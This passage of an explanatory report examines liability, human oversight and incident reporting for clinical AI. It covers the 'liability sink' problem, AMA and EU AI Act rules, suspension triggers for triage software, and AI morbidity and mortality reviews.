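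Widening autonomy in stages is still sensible. Phase one can expose crude errors before they reach patients, and phase two allows a physician to phone someone within days of a bad renewal. But the agreement's measures for moving through these phases are mostly approval rates, agreement rates, technical success and requests for a physician. It sets no threshold for any of them, and an annual review of clinical outcomes comes only in phase three. A system could therefore progress because physicians agree with it, without anyone measuring whether its patients stay well.

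A direct test of safety would follow patients after the renewal. Researchers could randomly assign people who request a refill to the AI or an ordinary clinic, then use hospital and pharmacy records to compare missed doses, emergency visits and harmful drug reactions. Unlike a count of the AI's errors, such a trial would also measure the benefit of getting tablets sooner. It would need many thousands of patients to detect rare harms, so the state would probably have to combine results from several clinics or states.

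A smaller study could test the checks. Independent physicians could interview a random sample of patients and obtain their full records, without seeing the AI's notes, then decide whether each renewal was safe. The testers could also submit requests from invented patients whose renewals should be refused, for example because a hospital stopped the drug last week. This would reveal cases where the AI and the reviewing physician both wrongly approve a request, which raise the agreement rate even though both made an error.

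## Who answers for the outcome, and who can switch the system off?

A refill AI and the physician who checks it may both approve a drug that injures the patient. The company wrote the AI's questions and the state agreed to the list of drugs, but the physician signed the approval, and a malpractice claim starts from the conduct of whoever treated the patient. One party can therefore be blamed for the mistakes of software that another controls.

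### How clinicians absorb the blame

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. Usually, software makes a recommendation and a clinician accepts or rejects it. This can reduce the clinician's part to a quick sense check, yet the law still treats the decision as the clinician's own. The clinician then absorbs liability, as a heat sink absorbs heat from a computer chip, without understanding how the software reached its recommendation or having practical control over it. Lawton and colleagues add that this could worsen the distress clinicians feel after a patient is harmed. The arrangement also leaves clinicians less able to work out with patients what those patients want, which is what clinicians do best.

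The argument describes a risk, and courts have decided few cases that could test it. Someone other than the clinician also often pays the damages. In England, for example, NHS hospitals are normally liable for their staff's negligence. But that does not protect a clinician's reputation or professional registration, and the intensive care nurse who wondered what she could say at an inquest was worried about those.

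Doctors may also risk liability when they reject the software's advice. Malpractice law judges them against the standard of care, meaning what a reasonable colleague would have done. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that this standard may come to include the use of AI. A doctor could then be at fault for overriding a correct recommendation as well as for following a wrong one.

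The American Medical Association, the largest US physicians' group, warns in *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it* that doctors probably face more liability if they rely on a tool whose developer is not open about how it works. Doctors would then bear part of the legal risk created by the developer's decision about what to disclose.

Contracts can widen the gap between control and blame. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable, whatever practical influence the tool had, because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems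 do, but the Alabama case shows that patients who sue cannot yet rely on this.

Patients also have trouble proving who was at fault. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted by Medical Brief, points out that they may be unable to find out how the product works, suggest a reasonable alternative design or show that the AI caused the injury. The developer, hospital and doctor may blame one another, and their contracts may already have shifted the liability among them.

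Digital Diagnostics, by contrast, says it has for years accepted liability for the output of its eye-screening system, LumineticsCore. The system gives its result on its own, so the company could hardly claim that a clinician made the decision. It also has a single task and published accuracy figures, which make the liability easier to estimate than it would be for a general-purpose chatbot.

### The AMA's division of responsibility

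In October 2026 the AMA published an issue brief that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that physicians should not have to stand between clinical AI and patient harm when much of the technology's development and deployment is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief also targets vendors' indemnification clauses.

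In an indemnification clause, one party promises to cover another's losses. Suppose a court awards a patient $1 million and holds the vendor responsible for 60% of it and the hospital for 40%. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the vendor, it may have to pay the vendor's $600,000 as well as its own $400,000. The vendor then has less financial reason to fix a model that only it can change.

In November the AMA called for state and federal laws to support its position. The table combines those demands with what each party controls.

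| Party | What it controls | What the AMA wants |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | The care of the patient and the use of the tool | Protection from liability if a product injures a patient although the physician used it as intended |
| Developer | The model, its updates and what users learn about it | Responsibility for harm from the product, adequate insurance, and disclosure of limitations and performance data |
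| Hospital, health system or insurer | Which products staff have to use | Responsibility for harmful errors when it requires a specific product |

The protection depends heavily on what "as intended" means, and the developer writes the instructions for use. If these tell the physician to verify every output, a physician who misses an error has arguably not used the product as intended and loses the protection. In an example from the AMA, a system makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, and the physician may be unable to verify the inputs. A law that protects physicians would therefore have to consider what they could realistically have checked.

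The AMA represents the doctors it wants to shield from liability, and a shield could weaken their incentive to check the software. But fear of a lawsuit does not help a doctor notice an error that the screen doesn't show. The prescribers in LaRocco and colleagues' survey also held organisations more responsible than individuals, although most of these prescribers were physicians themselves.

### What hospitals and developers reply

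Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how well their systems perform, arguing that many are "black boxes" whose flaws a hospital can't easily identify. This is a fair point about the model, but a hospital has information the vendor lacks, including what happened to its patients and which alerts its nurses ignored.

Developers can make the reverse argument. They do not decide which patients a hospital uses their product on, how many nurses are on duty or what staff must do when they receive an alert. If Michigan had copied Emory's much higher alert threshold for Epic's sepsis model, it would have been unreasonable to blame Epic alone for the patients the alerts missed.

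AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, also opposes new monitoring duties that apply regardless of a product's risk. It wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI. Software that measures a heart on a scan probably needs less monitoring than software that prescribes. But risk depends partly on how a hospital uses the product, and the manufacturer may learn that only by monitoring the product.

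Responsibility could instead fall on those who had the power to prevent the failure. If a model invents a diagnosis in a summary, the developer is best placed to reduce such errors. A hospital that requires fluids after every sepsis alert should answer for that rule, and a nurse who sees a dialysis catheter and says nothing also bears some responsibility. Many cases would involve all three, and a court would still have to divide the damages, but it would start by considering what each party could have changed as well as who signed.

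### Where the law places authority

US device law relies heavily on the professional who reads the output. Congress exempted some decision-support software from device regulation in 2016, and the FDA explained its interpretation of the exemption in January 2026 guidance. The exemption requires that a professional be able to independently review each recommendation, so the FDA advises developers to explain in plain language what information the software uses, how its algorithm works and how they validated it.

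The test is whether a clinician could review the recommendation, not whether clinicians do so or catch many errors. The new guidance is also more permissive than the 2022 version. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate. The software may be wrong that only one option is appropriate, and a clinician who sees no alternatives has less reason to question the recommendation.

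The European Union's AI Act divides oversight between the developer and the hospital. Article 14 requires developers to design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it safely. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs. If the hospital has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities.

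These duties address the liability-sink argument because they require the hospital to give its reviewers real authority as well as responsibility. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, report that breaching the duties for high-risk systems can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. They also cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

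The rules are harder to apply to some products. Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, applied the AI Act and the EU's medical device regulation to software that reads prostate scans. When the software classifies a scan with high confidence as showing no significant cancer, that result becomes the final diagnosis, and radiologists read only the other scans. Because radiologists don't see the cleared results, they can't override them, so oversight has to mean checking a sample of those scans or following what happens to the patients. Shojaei and colleagues found that the AI Act covers human oversight much more fully than the device regulation does, but that guidance on oversight and system updates is still limited.

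Dennstädt and colleagues write that the high-risk duties become enforceable in August 2026. The original Act set 2 August 2026 for uses listed in its Annex III, which include emergency triage, but gave AI in regulated products such as medical devices until 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amending package that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026, postpones these dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A hospital that uses an AI diagnostic device is therefore not yet subject to Article 26.

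A bill in the US Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238), would let an AI qualify as a prescriber if a state statute authorises it to prescribe the drug and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the technology. Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the bill in January 2025, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first. Utah's refill pilot instead relies on the state's promise not to enforce some of its licensing rules.

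| | Who is supposed to prevent a wrong action | Who may stop the software | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on decision support | The professional who reviews the recommendation | Not specified | In use, but guidance does not bind companies |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People the hospital appoints, using controls the developer builds in | The appointed people; the hospital must suspend a risky system | Law, with the high-risk duties still to apply |
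| H.R. 238 | The FDA and the state, before the AI may prescribe | Not specified | A bill, referred to committee |

The bill would leave open who is liable for a bad prescription. It also has no equivalent of suspending a doctor's licence. The FDA could withdraw its authorisation and a state could repeal its statute, but a clinic that discovers a dangerous pattern of prescriptions needs a faster way to stop the system.

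### What a hospital has to settle before use

A hospital can create that faster method without waiting for a regulator. The AMA has published a toolkit that advises health systems to set up governance, accountability and oversight processes for AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA issues AI guidance for health systems*. The plan for each product has to name people and numbers. The table shows how a clinic might do this for software that screens patients' messages and passes the urgent ones to a nurse.

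| Question | Example of an answer |
|---|---|
| Who monitors the system? | The lead nurse, who has 200 messages that the software rated routine re-read each week |
| What result triggers suspension? | Six or more urgent messages in that sample, or one serious injury linked to a missed message |
| Who may take it offline? | Any senior nurse on duty, without asking permission; only the medical director may restart it |
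| What replaces it? | Nurses read every message, with help from a reserve rota |
| Who approves a supplier's update? | The medical director, after the new version passes a test on old messages |

The clinic makes it easier to stop the software than to restart it because an unnecessary stop gives nurses more to read for a day, whereas a premature restart could leave a heart attack unnoticed. The nurse also needs to know that nobody will discipline her for stopping the software unnecessarily. The UC Davis nurse who feared punishment for overriding a sepsis alert would probably have hesitated to switch off the whole system.

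The clinic can calculate the trade-off in choosing the trigger. Suppose 1% of the messages the software rates as routine are urgent, so a sample of 200 contains two urgent messages on average. The clinic accepts this rate but wants to know if it rises to 4%.

| Urgent messages needed to trigger a stop | Chance of a stop in a week when the rate is still 1% | Chance of a stop in a week when the rate is 4% |
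|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 96% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 81% |

With a trigger of four, false alarms would stop the software about every seven weeks, and staff might start to ignore the rule. With a trigger of six, false alarms would occur about once in 62 weeks, but the clinic would miss a fourfold increase in errors in about one week out of five. Whoever picks the trigger decides how long patients may go on using a faulty system, so the clinic should choose it before the software goes live, when nobody yet depends on the time it saves.

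The power to stop the software is only useful if the clinic can work without it. Suppose the clinic receives 1,000 messages a day and the software passes 300 to nurses, who spend one minute on each, or five hours in total. If the clinic turns the software off, nurses have to read all 1,000, which takes nearly 17 hours. A manager who cannot find the extra 12 hours of nursing time will be under pressure to leave a faulty system running. Regular practice runs would show whether the reserve rota works and prepare the clinic for an outage or for the vendor switching the service off.

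Some failures call for a narrower response than switching the whole system off. If the software misses urgent messages only when they are in Spanish, the clinic can send all Spanish messages to nurses and keep using the software for the rest. If the trouble began with an update, the clinic can return to the previous version, provided the vendor still offers it.

Control over updates is the hardest power for a hospital to secure because many language models run on the vendor's computers. The medical director's approval means little if the vendor can replace the model overnight, as Tessa's supplier did when it added generated answers. The contract has to require the vendor to give notice of changes, keep the old version available during testing and put a version number in every log entry. If an urgent security fix can't wait for the clinic's test, the clinic can pause the software until it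 has tested the new version.

Regulatory approval does not replace this local check. The FDA lets device makers agree with it in advance on a plan for future changes, then make those changes without a new application. This lets useful corrections reach patients sooner, but the agency does not test each new version on a particular hospital's patients.

### Reviewing failures one case at a time

Monitoring can show that a system is getting worse without showing why a particular patient nearly received the wrong drug. Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where colleagues reconstruct a death or complication and look for ways to prevent another. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar review for AI errors and near misses in healthcare institutions.

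The process has five steps:

1. A clinician's report, an audit or routine monitoring identifies an error, a near miss or unsafe use of the software.
2. Frontline staff record what the AI produced, what a safe output would have been, what they did and what harm resulted or could have resulted.
3. The hospital preserves the evidence, including the input, the output, the model's version, what the user saw on the screen and any logs.
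4. A group with clinical, technical and safety expertise reconstructs the case and classifies it.
5. The group assigns a correction to a named person, with a deadline and a follow-up.

The classification separates the trigger (what exposed the weakness), the mechanism (how the software or workflow produced the risk), the clinical pathway (how it affected care) and the corrective action (what the hospital will do about it). In one of Mui and colleagues' invented cases, a 54-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis asks a new doctor to refill her methotrexate. Her pill bottle is labelled 10 mg daily, and the records from her previous clinic give no frequency. Claude Opus 4.7 recommended the daily refill, although patients with this disease normally take the drug once a week and daily doses can kill.

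The trigger is the incomplete record combined with the wrong label. The mechanism is that the model accepts the label, and the pathway is a dangerous recommendation that a doctor might sign. The corrective actions include a fixed rule that checks how often the patient takes methotrexate, and a pharmacist's review of high-risk refills. If the hospital had recorded only "physician approved wrong dose", it might have sent the physician on a course and left the software unchanged.

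Reviews like this could reveal near misses that never become injury reports, and failures that several parties contributed to. They would also expose missing evidence. If nobody can tell which model version produced an output, Mui and colleagues want the hospital to record that as a weakness in its own governance. The reviewers need to be independent of the developer and vendor, and to have the authority to assign corrections to clinical departments, technical staff and the vendor. A hospital cannot force a vendor to retrain a model, but it can restrict how staff use the product until the vendor does.

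No hospital has yet tested whether the method prevents errors. Two clinicians agreed on all 20 classifications across five invented cases, but both had helped write the proposal. Reviewers at other hospitals, working from incomplete records, would probably agree less often. The method also depends on somebody realising that AI was involved, and a false diagnosis that AI entered in a patient's record may look no different from one a doctor entered. It does not cover errors by consumer chatbots that people use at home, such as ChatGPT Health.

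Mui and colleagues want the reviews to be blameless, and US law can keep such safety discussions out of lawsuits if the hospital follows certain procedures. Staff are then more likely to admit mistakes, but an injured patient who is struggling to prove what the software did may be unable to see the best analysis of it. The protection does not cover the original medical record, so the patient's case may depend on whether the hospital also kept the AI's inputs and outputs there.

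### Sharing reports between hospitals

ECRI, a US non-profit that investigates medical errors and device failures, named the misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026. It is expanding its reporting network and plans to work with the FDA. A hospital that sees a rare fault only once may dismiss it as chance, but if ten hospitals each report a case in which the same software left out an allergy, a shared network could reveal the pattern. Working with the FDA could bring that pattern to a regulator with the power to act on it.

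Existing US rules produce a much narrower set of reports. Device manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Hospitals must report device-related deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and device-related serious injuries to the manufacturer. They do not have to report a malfunction that a nurse caught in time. Individual doctors and nurses may report problems to the FDA but are not required to.

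These rules also apply only to medical devices. Bettelheim notes that the FDA does not oversee all AI in healthcare. Decision-support software that meets the agency's test for exemption, for example, falls outside its device rules. The exemption is based on the assumption that clinicians will catch the software's errors, but it also removes the manufacturer's duty to report the errors they miss. ECRI's network could collect reports about such software because it need not be limited to products that legally count as devices.

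According to Shojaei and colleagues, the EU's device regulation requires manufacturers to report statistically significant increases in non-serious incidents, which can give warning before anyone is badly hurt. The AI Act has no equivalent requirement.

As with the TruDi reports, hospitals that pooled their reports could not calculate a failure rate without data on how often staff used the product. Vendors hold much of this data, and a hospital can ask for it in the contract. In the United States, joining ECRI's network and reviewing AI failures both remain voluntary. A clinic that finds an invented diagnosis in a patient's record can correct it without telling the vendor, the FDA or the next clinic that uses the same software.
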